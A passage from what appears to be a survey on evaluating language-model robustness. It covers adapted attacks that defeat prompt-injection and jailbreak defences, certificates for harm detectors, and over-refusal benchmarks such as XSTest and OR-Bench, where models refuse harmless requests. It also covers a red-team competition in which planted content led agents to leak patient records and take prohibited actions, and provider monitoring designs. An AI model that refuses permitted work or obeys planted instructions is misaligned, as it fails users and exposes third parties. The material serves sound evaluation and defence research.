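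In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* had succeeded in 2% of cases, and the adapted attack succeeded in 96%. For two defences that rely on the wording of the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%.

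The method of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier as a worst-case formulation of jailbreak defence, also failed. It adds a fixed string to the prompt. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that it reduced the attack success rate to 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2, and they described it as resistant to adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues then attacked it and succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. The two teams used different sets of requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Zhou and colleagues had also proved that their method reduces the success rate of the attacks it was optimised against, but the proof does not cover other attacks.

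The filter PIGuard did better than most, though attacks against it succeeded 71% of the time. *AutoDojo*'s attacks later succeeded in only 8.2% of cases against a 2026 model protected by the same filter. Both the attacks and the model had changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects real progress.

The 12 results undermine the use of low success rates on fixed attacks as evidence about adversaries who can respond to the defence. They do not show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The study did not measure how much effort each defence adds, and a defence that fails against a well-funded team might still satisfy a requirement that covers only attackers with small budgets.

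Randomness can make a defence look stronger than it is, even against an adapted attack. In the experiment with 50 forbidden requests, defences that randomly altered the prompt still produced refusals 62% to 88% of the time under an attack that reduced refusals to zero for most other defences. The researchers do not believe these figures, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means. They suspect that the randomness hindered the search and that the attack missed many prompts that would have worked, a doubt that a mathematical guarantee would remove.

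### What a certificate proves

For jailbreaks, the practical certificates usually cover a detector that flags harmful requests, not the model's answers. As in the text classification described earlier, they guarantee that no change to a request within a set limit alters the detector's decision.

Suppose the detector makes many copies of a prompt and hides each token in each copy with probability β. It then classifies every copy as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold τ. Let p be the average for a harmful request, and let an adversary replace d of its tokens. In a share βᵈ of the copies, all the replaced tokens are hidden, so the adversary's changes make no difference there. At worst, the changes remove every "harmful" verdict from the other copies. The new average is therefore at least

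p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.995, this lower limit is 0.095 for one replaced token and 0.005 for two. For three it is below zero, so the calculation guarantees nothing. If τ is below 0.005, the certificate covers any two replacements.

The results in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* are close to this example. A detector built on GPT-4o, with tokens replaced at random instead of hidden, had certificates covering an average of 2.02 tokens. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence that alters random characters, had an average of 3.84 characters under the same analysis, about the length of a short word. A Llama 3 8B detector reached 6.41 tokens when the first ten tokens of a request were left unaltered and only the text after them was certified. That figure covers replacements within a fixed stretch of text, so it does not mean that an adversary can safely be allowed to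 add six tokens.

These certificates depend on a very sensitive detector. The researchers set the threshold τ at 0.000046, so the detector flags a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. At a threshold of 0.1, the average certificate fell to zero in the configurations they checked. They chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts from one benchmark and warn that this does not establish the false-alarm rate elsewhere. They estimated p for each certificate from a million altered copies, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

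Better mathematics would not extend the certificates very far for short requests, because replacing one word, such as "forge" with "renew", can make a harmful request harmless. The researchers estimated by hand how many tokens an adversary could replace in each request before it might stop being harmful. The average was 2.12, only slightly more than the certificates covered.

In principle, longer texts allow larger certificates. Repeating each request five times raised the estimated limit set by meaning to 14.6 tokens, but the certificates stayed below seven. Random alteration treats every token alike, so it sometimes destroys all the words that show the request is harmful. The proof also uses no information about the detector except the average p, so it has to hold for the worst detector with that average.

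A jailbreaker can reword the entire request. The new prompt is then far outside any of these limits, so the certificate, though still true, does not cover it.

### An impossibility argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that no wider guarantee is possible for a model that retains any tendency to misbehave. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

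P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the initial weight of the bad component. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights of the two components, in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence of the prompt is typical of P₋, it multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β on average, where β now measures how easily the two components can be told apart. After n such sentences, the odds are roughly α · e^(βn). However small α is, a long enough prompt makes the bad component dominate.

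Their theorem puts the sufficient length, in sentences, at

(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ).

Behaviour is scored from −1 to 1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad component's. For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bad component starts with a weight α of about 1 in 66 million, and a prompt of just over four sentences is enough to bring the average score that close. Making α a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences to the prompt needed.

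Common safeguards force the adversary to write a longer prompt but do not rule out the attack. If the developer generates n responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the theorem's required prompt length grows by log(n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 for 1,000 responses when β is 5. Standing instructions increase the required length in proportion to how long they are. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the prompt and favour the good component, so the adversary has to write more.

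The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the bad component has a weight above zero, remains bad after every possible prompt, and stays distinguishable from the good one as the prompt grows. A language model normally gives some probability to every text, but that does not show that it contains such a component. Safety training might make a model more likely to refuse as a prompt becomes more obviously malicious. Wolf and colleagues could not extract real components from a model, so they trained a separate copy of Llama 2 13B to misbehave as a substitute. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences written by that copy, as the theory predicted. They tested traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, but not whether the model would provide dangerous instructions.

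The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed and that nothing intervenes inside the model while it runs. It does not cover a separate filter that can block every response. It gives the length of a successful prompt but no limit on the effort an adversary without a misbehaving copy would need to find one, so it does not rule out a low failure rate against adversaries with a small budget. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but they estimate that the limit would have to be a handful of sentences, which is too short for someone who wants a contract checked or a report summarised.

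## Conflicts between resistance, usefulness and privacy

A chatbot that refuses every request never gives dangerous instructions, follows instructions planted in an email or reveals a patient's notes. It meets every tolerance in the general definition but is useless, so the definition includes a usefulness floor.

A minimum score for overall usefulness is a weak safeguard against unnecessary refusals. If one request in a thousand concerns poisons or drug doses, an assistant could refuse them all, including questions from nurses, and still answer 99.9% of requests. Testers therefore measure refusals separately on harmless requests that look dangerous.

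### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the rules permit. Safety training that makes a model refuse more toxic prompts can also make it refuse harmless prompts that resemble them (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). A standard example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes an answer in which Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

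The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. XSTest, a widely used test set, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, so a model cannot do well by treating them all alike. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marks the words likely to cause a refusal. A companion set covers multi-turn conversations.

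Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that when a system looks up documents before answering, harmful text in those documents can make the model refuse a harmless question. An adversary who can plant a document might therefore be able to attack the system's availability by stopping it from answering honest users.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal in 21 open models and the share of harmful prompts each answered unsafely. These are the OR-Bench results for six of them.

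| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of answering harmful ones was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially unrelated to its vulnerability. But this result depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both. Without it, their OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to answer fewer harmful ones. With only about twenty models, that correlation could still be due to chance.

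Qwen2.5 32B did well on both measures, so the trade-off is not universal. However, the harmful prompts were plain requests that no attacker had adapted to the model. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B answered only 0.16% of them unsafely, but an attack that rewrote its prompts succeeded against the same model on 97% of requests in tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues. The audit therefore compares usefulness with safety in ordinary use, which is easier to achieve than robustness.

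The measured rate at which a model refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on the test set. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% in XSTest, while Teuken 7B, a European model, refused 4.6% and 11.1% respectively. The true XSTest rates are probably higher, because the published percentages are consistent with dividing the number of refusals by all 450 prompts in the set, only 250 of which are safe.

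Refusals are easier to judge than harm. Over-refusal rates measured by two language-model judges correlated almost perfectly (0.990), but their rates of unsafe answers correlated much less (0.356). Simple methods of detecting refusals can still mislead. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal whenever its beginning resembles a stock refusal, so an apology followed by a full answer could count.

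Commercial developers report much lower over-refusal rates on their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. On cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, responded safely to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

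### When harmful requests are rare

Even a very low false-alarm rate can affect many people. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter then blocks about 5,000 permitted requests, and only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. That share would be lower if the filter missed some harmful requests.

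The same filter looks nearly perfect in a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, where it blocks all the harmful ones and only five others. Scores that combine both kinds of request depend on the mix. One such score is F1, which *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses to compare methods of safety training:

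F1 = 2h / (2h + w + m),

where h is the number of harmful requests refused, w the number of harmless requests wrongly refused and m the number of harmful requests missed. The filter's F1 is 99.8% in the balanced test and 3.8% on the service, although its error rates are the same in both.

Whether 5,000 blocked requests are too many depends on what the filter prevents. If an honest user needs a minute to reword each one, the total delay is about 83 hours. That delay would be easy to justify if the filter denied 100 people help with a biological weapon, but clearly not if it prevented 100 rude poems. The delay also mainly affects people whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as nurses, virologists and security engineers.

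In 2026, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses. The company also reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, so a developer can reduce false alarms without giving up all of the margin.

### Robust training and membership leakage

Defences can also reduce privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether training an image classifier to resist small changes to its inputs makes membership inference easier. They tried six defences on three image datasets (faces, clothing and CIFAR-10) and compared the results with those of ordinary classifiers.

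In the simplest attack, the adversary guesses that an image was in the training data if the classifier is very confident of the correct label. In another, the adversary alters the image within the allowed bound, then checks how confident the classifier still is. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for whichever of the two attacks was more successful against each classifier.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, new images | Membership advantage |
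|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 96.1% | 46.6% | 0.51 |
| Difference-based | 76.1% | 46.5% | 0.34 |

Robust training makes a classifier's predictions stable in a small region around each training image, but this stability carries over only partly to new images. A classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method withstood attacks on 96% of its training images and 47% of new ones. An adversary can therefore attack an image and, if the predicted label does not change, take that as evidence that the image was in the training data. The adversary's advantage in identifying training images grew with the perturbation bound used in training, from 0.33 at 2/255 to 0.45 at 4/255 and 0.51 at 8/255.

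All six defences increased leakage, but not equally. The difference-based method, which penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and altered images, was as robust on new images as Mądry and colleagues' method and gave the adversary a third less advantage. The experiment therefore shows that particular training methods increase leakage, but doesn't prove that every robust classifier must leak.

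A hospital that trained a scan classifier with one of these methods might expose information about its patients. The risk for language models is less clear, because developers usually use a separate set of forbidden requests to train them to resist attacks. Any extra leakage might then come mostly from those requests rather than from patients' letters used earlier in training.

### Refusals that confirm a secret

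If a neighbour asks the hospital's assistant what Anna's psychiatric notes say, it replies, "I can't share Anna's psychiatric notes." When he asks about Ben, it replies, "There are no psychiatric notes for Ben." Neither reply quotes any file, and a judge who read only the first would count it as a correct refusal, but the neighbour can tell from the two together that Anna has psychiatric notes.

If 5% of local people have such notes, the first reply raises his estimate for Anna from 5% to 100%. If the assistant also refused questions about 10% of the people without notes, a refusal would still raise the estimate, but only to about 34%. The estimate stays at 5% only if the reply is the same whether or not the notes exist. Testers therefore have to run the assistant twice, with and without the record, and compare the replies.

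The hospital can meet the requirement by checking the user's permission before searching for the record and giving everyone without permission the same reply. A doctor with permission can still learn that a record does not exist. The assistant becomes less useful to a relative without permission, who cannot tell whether they lack access or have misspelt the name.

Explaining refusals raises a similar problem. A specific reason helps an honest user correct a request, but it may also reveal the fact behind the refusal or show a jailbreaker what to change.

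### Monitoring users to detect misuse

A provider can detect an attack spread over several conversations only if it keeps the conversations long enough to compare them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy that took effect on 9 June 2026 for the company's most capable models. The policy requires Anthropic to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously did not keep. Anthropic explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and that espionage campaigns may become visible only across many requests.

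Automated systems scan the stored conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can read those flagged as potentially harmful. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. After 30 days, the system deletes the data unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

The base-rate problem also affects privacy. If staff reviewed everything flagged by the filter in the earlier example, they would read about 5,000 innocent requests to find 100 harmful ones. The stored conversations also give thieves a new target.

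Many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to use models under this policy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative, which entered public beta in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data there and sends the customer an alert with details of the suspicious conversations (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the conversations. For other customers, 30-day retention remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

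The new design protects a bank's secrets from Anthropic, but the bank's security staff can still read what its employees typed. It should work well against a thief using stolen credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. If the customer is the adversary, however, the customer still receives the detailed alert, and Anthropic cannot read the conversations to check that alert. An attack spread across several companies may also go unnoticed if each company's share looks harmless. Anthropic's real-time filters still check all traffic.

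OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, and have people review flagged content where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Neither company's announcement gives detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the added privacy reduces resistance.

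### Where privacy helps resistance

The mathematics of differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record, can also certify a classifier against small changes to its input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) applies it to images by treating pixels as records.

The method adds random noise inside the classifier and averages each label's score, a number between 0 and 1, over many runs. If there is enough noise to give the guarantee for every allowed change to the image, and δ is zero, then no change can raise or lower an average score by more than a factor of e^ε. Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the size of the change. The classifier is therefore certain to keep the label y if

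s(y) > e^(2ε) · s(j) for every other label j,

where s(y) and s(j) are the average scores for the original image. Take ε = 0.5 and average scores of 0.7 for "ship" and 0.2 for "frog". An adversary can lower the first to 0.42 at most and raise the second to 0.33 at most, so the label remains "ship".

This certificate protects the prediction from changes to the input, but protecting the training images would require noise during training. A certified classifier can still leak its training data, as Song and colleagues found with three defences that used other kinds of certificate.

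Differentially private training limits how well any attack, including a jailbreak nobody has invented yet, can extract a training record, such as the one with Anna's four-digit code. But it does not protect records the assistant looks up after training, or stop the model from learning dangerous instructions that appear in many documents.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable

In the NIST presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) states that no AI system can maximise every attribute of trustworthiness at once, and gives accuracy and adversarial robustness as an example. The slides offer no proof. Some conflicts follow from the definitions, while others have appeared only with particular methods.

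| Conflict | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Catching more harmful requests or blocking fewer permitted ones | Proved for a filter with one adjustable threshold | A stricter threshold can only add blocked requests of either kind, but a better filter can improve both rates |
| Hiding whether a record exists or telling anyone who asks that there is none | Proved | The second aim requires different replies in the two cases |
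| Limiting what adversaries can infer or answering closely related honest questions | Proved for a given leakage limit | Glukhov and colleagues' limit applies to any system that meets the requirement |
| Hiding each training record or recalling a fact found in only one | Proved for given privacy parameters | Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the answer |
| Refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones | Observed in some models | Qwen2.5 32B did well on both in OR-Bench |
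| Resisting small changes or hiding membership | Observed in six defences | Leakage differed at the same level of robustness |
| Detecting spread-out attacks or keeping conversations private | Depends on the design | Someone must store data, but the provider's staff need not be able to read it |

A better method can reduce a conflict that comes from the method itself. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) changes how a model chooses its next token, without further training. On five datasets, this reduced the refusal rate for harmless queries by an average of 10.35%, while the rate for malicious queries rose by 0.13%. The original models could therefore improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, but these results do not show whether the improved models would withstand an adversary who adapts to the new method.

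A system is on the Pareto frontier of a group if no other system in the group does better on one requirement without doing worse on another. In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench figures, only Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral 7B are on the frontier. Every other model could improve on at least one measure without getting worse on the other, so an unavoidable trade-off does not explain its results.

### Reporting the requirements separately

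A single average can make a dangerous system look better than a safe one. In this invented example, a hospital compares two versions of its assistant.

| Requirement | Highest rate allowed | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under attack | 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Harmless medical questions refused | 3% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Attempts that expose another patient's notes | 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.0005% |
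| Average of the three | None | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Version A has the better average, but it exposes patients' notes 300 times as often as the hospital allows. Version B meets every requirement. A report should therefore give each rate beside its limit. The figures must also come from the same version with the same settings, because otherwise a developer could test resistance with a strict filter and usefulness with a lenient one.

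A combined score does little damage if the separate results appear beside it. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), for example, reports a trade-off score alongside attack success rates and over-refusal on three test sets.

An average can also hide differences within one requirement. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a test set about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of the set's harmful prompts, but to 9.0% of those about mental disability. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, warn that the overall accuracy of membership attacks can understate the privacy risk to particular people, and propose a risk score for each record.

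Testers can deal with this by reporting the worst-affected group's result alongside the average. They need enough prompts for each group, because with many small groups, one will probably look bad by chance.

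## Evaluating a system against the whole definition

The evaluations described so far mostly test one clause of the definition at a time, using different models and judges. A hospital deciding whether to use a particular system needs to know how that system does on every clause.

### A competition across several clauses

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that covered more of the definition's clauses than most tests do. Gray Swan AI ran it on its own platform for a month in spring 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Their attempts, about 1.8 million in total, produced more than 62,000 policy violations.

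The organisers divided the violations into four categories. These are the shares of user sessions in which an attack succeeded.

| Violation | Attacks in chat | Attacks through planted content | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited action, carried out with the agent's tools | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content, such as malicious code | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
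| Conflicting objective (the agent adopts a harmful goal against its rules) | 7.0% | No figure | 7.0% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Prohibited actions were the rarest violation in chat and the most common when the attacker planted content for the agent to read. A developer who tested only chat would have thought they were the smallest of the four problems. Participants may not have attacked the same scenarios in both ways, though, so the scenarios could explain part of the difference.

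The overall rate of 12.7% also depends on what is counted. About 3.4% of single attempts succeeded, and this rate reflects the risk from one message. The rate rises to 100% when the risk is from a large crowd with a month to try, because participants produced every violation the organisers had asked for against every model.

Automated judges gave the first verdicts, and human experts reviewed difficult appeals. Participants had no reason to appeal when an attack was judged successful, so this process was better at catching missed violations than false alarms. For a follow-up benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and replayed the 4,700 they kept against 19 models. The attacks produced 20% to 60% of the targeted violations with one query each, depending on the model, and nearly all of them on most models with ten. More capable models were not consistently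 harder to attack.

In one scenario, which resembles the hospital assistant, an agent working as a medical clerk had access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions told it never to look up anyone except the current user, but no software enforced this rule. Participants had to get it to reveal another patient's record, and they did. Confidentiality attacks in chat succeeded in 7.8% of sessions, while the hospital in the earlier example tolerated exposure in 0.001% of attempts. A session can contain several attempts and the models are old, but neither fact comes close to explaining a difference that large.

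The competition's main results include no measure of usefulness, and they leave out training records and honest mistakes.

### Ordinary and attacked performance

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers fewer clauses of the definition, but it compares each system's results with and without jailbreaks. Testers first send a system 1,200 plain prompts from twelve categories of risk, as an ordinary user might. They then apply jailbreak methods and grade the responses by the same rubric. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the "Resilience Gap".

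Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack than without it. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two. No system did better under attack, and none received a grade above Good under attack, the middle of the five grades.

The grades are coarse. On the published scale, where a lower score is better, Good appears to run from 7.7% to 23.1%. A system that went from 8% to 23% under attack would keep its grade, while one that went from 7.6% to 7.8% would drop a grade. The four systems that kept their grades may therefore have become much less safe. MLCommons publishes the ordinary grade beside the attacked one, so readers can see whether a system with a small gap was already graded poorly before the attack. But nobody can use the results to choose a product, because MLCommons withheld the systems' names.

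Version 0.5 is still the latest with scores, and MLCommons lists it as a draft. Version 0.7, released in February 2026, describes a method for building benchmarks and contains no results (MLCommons, 2026). In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that well-known styles of jailbreak dominate most test collections. A model trained against those styles scores well, even though other kinds of attack may still work on it. Their method classifies attacks by how they manipulate the model, puts each prompt in exactly one category and samples from all the categories. Testers can then report a failure rate for each kind of manipulation. They can also check the judge's accuracy on each kind, because a judge that is accurate on average may regularly miss successful attacks of one kind.

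In Maple and colleagues' method, every test is a single message in a new conversation. The method also excludes instructions planted in outside content, tampering with training, and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. These exclusions make results easier to repeat, but they leave out the planted-instruction attacks that were so successful in the 2025 competition. The Resilience Gap also does not measure usefulness.

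Results for single messages are a poor guide to results for longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested models both ways and found that the difference in attack success rate ranged from −34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Scale AI's *Fortress* adds the missing measure of usefulness. It contains more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on subjects such as terrorism and financial crime, each paired with a harmless one, and gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score. The leaderboard shows both scores but ranks models by risk alone.

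### Two outside tests of Claude Fable 5

In 2026 two groups outside Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5 and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. The research non-profit FAR.AI said in a press release that the model "did not fail once" (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Franco concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

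| | FAR.AI | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | Weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks | 7,826 requests in ten categories, including misinformation and fraud |
| Attacks | 1,500 combinations of published techniques | Rewriting by another language model, one-off persuasion and fixed disguises |
| Success | One attack works on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain | One request gets an answer that at least four of five judge models call harmful |
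| Result for Fable 5 | No success, after a search costing about $14,200 | 620 successes |

Both results can be true. FAR.AI was looking for a reusable attack that would work across a whole subject, often called a universal jailbreak, while Franco counted individual answers. In cybersecurity, which both tested, Franco's two main methods succeeded in only 0.28% of attempts against Fable 5. Most of his successes were in categories that FAR.AI did not test.

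FAR.AI's search also failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found a universal jailbreak for about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 on Grok 4.5. The search that cost $14,200 found nothing, so that figure is a lower limit on the cost of a jailbreak with this method. An adversary who invents a new technique might pay less.

Franco's laboratory, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, develops the attack software he used, so it has an interest in showing that the software works. To guard against exaggeration, he used five judges from five companies and reported how the results change with the number of votes required. These are his main figures for three Anthropic models.

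| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting succeeded | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording succeeded | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The pooled rate averages a strong attack with a weaker one, which understates the danger from an adversary who can try both. Franco's counts imply that such an adversary would succeed on 5.0% to 5.4% of requests against Fable 5 and on 8.8% to 16.4% against Fable 5.1, depending on how often both methods succeed on the same request.

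The newest of the three models did worst, but Franco attacked it with a newer attacking model. He argues that this cannot explain the whole gap, partly because the difference under repeated rewriting is "exactly zero" once unanswered attempts are left out. His results table contradicts that claim of zero difference, with 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. The gap under persuasion is about eighteenfold, large enough that Fable 5.1 is probably weaker there, but measuring how much weaker would require rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacking model.

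Leaving out unanswered attempts also makes Fable 5 look about as vulnerable to repeated rewriting as Opus 4.8 (10.13%). Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage comes mostly from declining to engage. But a safeguard is supposed to decline harmful requests, so the figure to compare with a tolerance is 5.02%, which includes the unanswered attempts. His test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 also refuses harmless ones.

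The judges disagreed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro calling 66.5% of the suspected successes harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The pooled rate for Fable 5.1 is 9.91% if one vote is enough and 4.11% if the vote must be unanimous. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. Franco also read a small sample of the answers that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began by refusing or by warning the user, but most of those then supplied the substance anyway, so a judge who read only the opening would misclassify them.

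Neither test measured prompt injection or the exposure of real records. Both groups tested how well a model withholds dangerous answers, so a hospital would have to run its own tests for most of the definition.

### A specification for a hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital wants to test its assistant before patients use it. The assistant answers medical questions, looks up records, reads letters from outside clinics and books appointments. The hospital trained the underlying model on old patient letters. The testers know the whole design, including the instructions and filters, and can adapt their attacks to it.

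| Requirement | Adversary and budget | Judge | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers | A patient with an account, 50 messages per request | Two pharmacists who read the full responses | 1% of requests |
| No restricted answers, such as a diagnosis | The same | Two staff members who apply the written policy and know the user's role | 5% of requests |
| Correct answers despite false evidence | An outsider who can send one false letter per question, without instructions in it | The known correct answer | 2% of questions the assistant otherwise gets right |
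| No hijacked actions | An outsider who can send one letter with hidden instructions, after 100 trial versions | The log of the assistant's actions | 0.5% of cases |
| No exposure of another patient's notes | A patient with an account, 50 messages per attempt | Software that looks for invented details planted in test records | 0.001% of attempts |
| No disclosure of whose letters were in the training data | An outsider who can see token probabilities, 10,000 queries | A referee with the list of training letters | Membership advantage of 0.05 |
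| Usefulness | None | Doctors, and the booking log | At most 3% of harmless questions refused, at least 85% of bookings completed |

Each requirement has its own adversary because the people who would want each failure have different access to the assistant. A patient can type to it for an hour, while a fraudster outside the hospital may only be able to send it a letter. The requirements also need different judges, since software can check a booking, but only someone with medical training can tell whether an answer about drug doses would help a poisoner.

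Here are some invented results.

| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1 of 600 requests (0.2%) | Pass |
| Restricted answers | 11 of 400 requests, and another 14 disputed | Undecided |
| False evidence | 38 of 270 questions (14.1%) | Fail |
| Hijacked actions | 23 of 1,000 cases (2.3%) | Fail |
| Another patient's notes | 0 of 30,000 attempts | Undecided |
| Training letters | Advantage of 0.03 | Pass, against the attacks tried |
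| Usefulness | 1.8% of 1,000 harmless questions refused, 91% of bookings completed | Pass |

With one success in 600 requests, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar requests is below about 0.8%. Two successes in 400 would have given a measured rate of 0.5%, also under the limit, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.6%. The hospital should therefore decide before testing how many requests it needs for a pass to be good evidence that the true rate is under the limit.

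The two undecided results need different remedies. For restricted answers, the rate is 2.75% if the disputed cases don't count and 6.25% if they do, so whoever wrote the policy has to rule on them. For patients' notes, the testers saw no failures in 30,000 attempts, but that only shows that the true rate is probably below 0.01%, which is ten times the limit. The hospital would do better to add the permission check described earlier, which engineers can inspect directly, than to pay for ten times as many attempts.

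The assistant fails as a whole, however well it does on dangerous questions. Suppose the hospital responds by taking away the booking tool whenever the assistant has read an outside letter. Hijacked bookings fall to zero, but many bookings start with a referral letter, so the assistant now completes only 64% of bookings and no longer meets the usefulness requirement. Staff could instead approve the bookings that start with a letter. After any change, the hospital has to run all the tests again.

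### The case for smaller problems

Specifications of this kind take a lot of work to test, and the results may still be inconclusive. Rando and colleagues argue that the problem is general, and that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and evaluate as researchers have moved from classifiers to language models. In 2025 they warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. The version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

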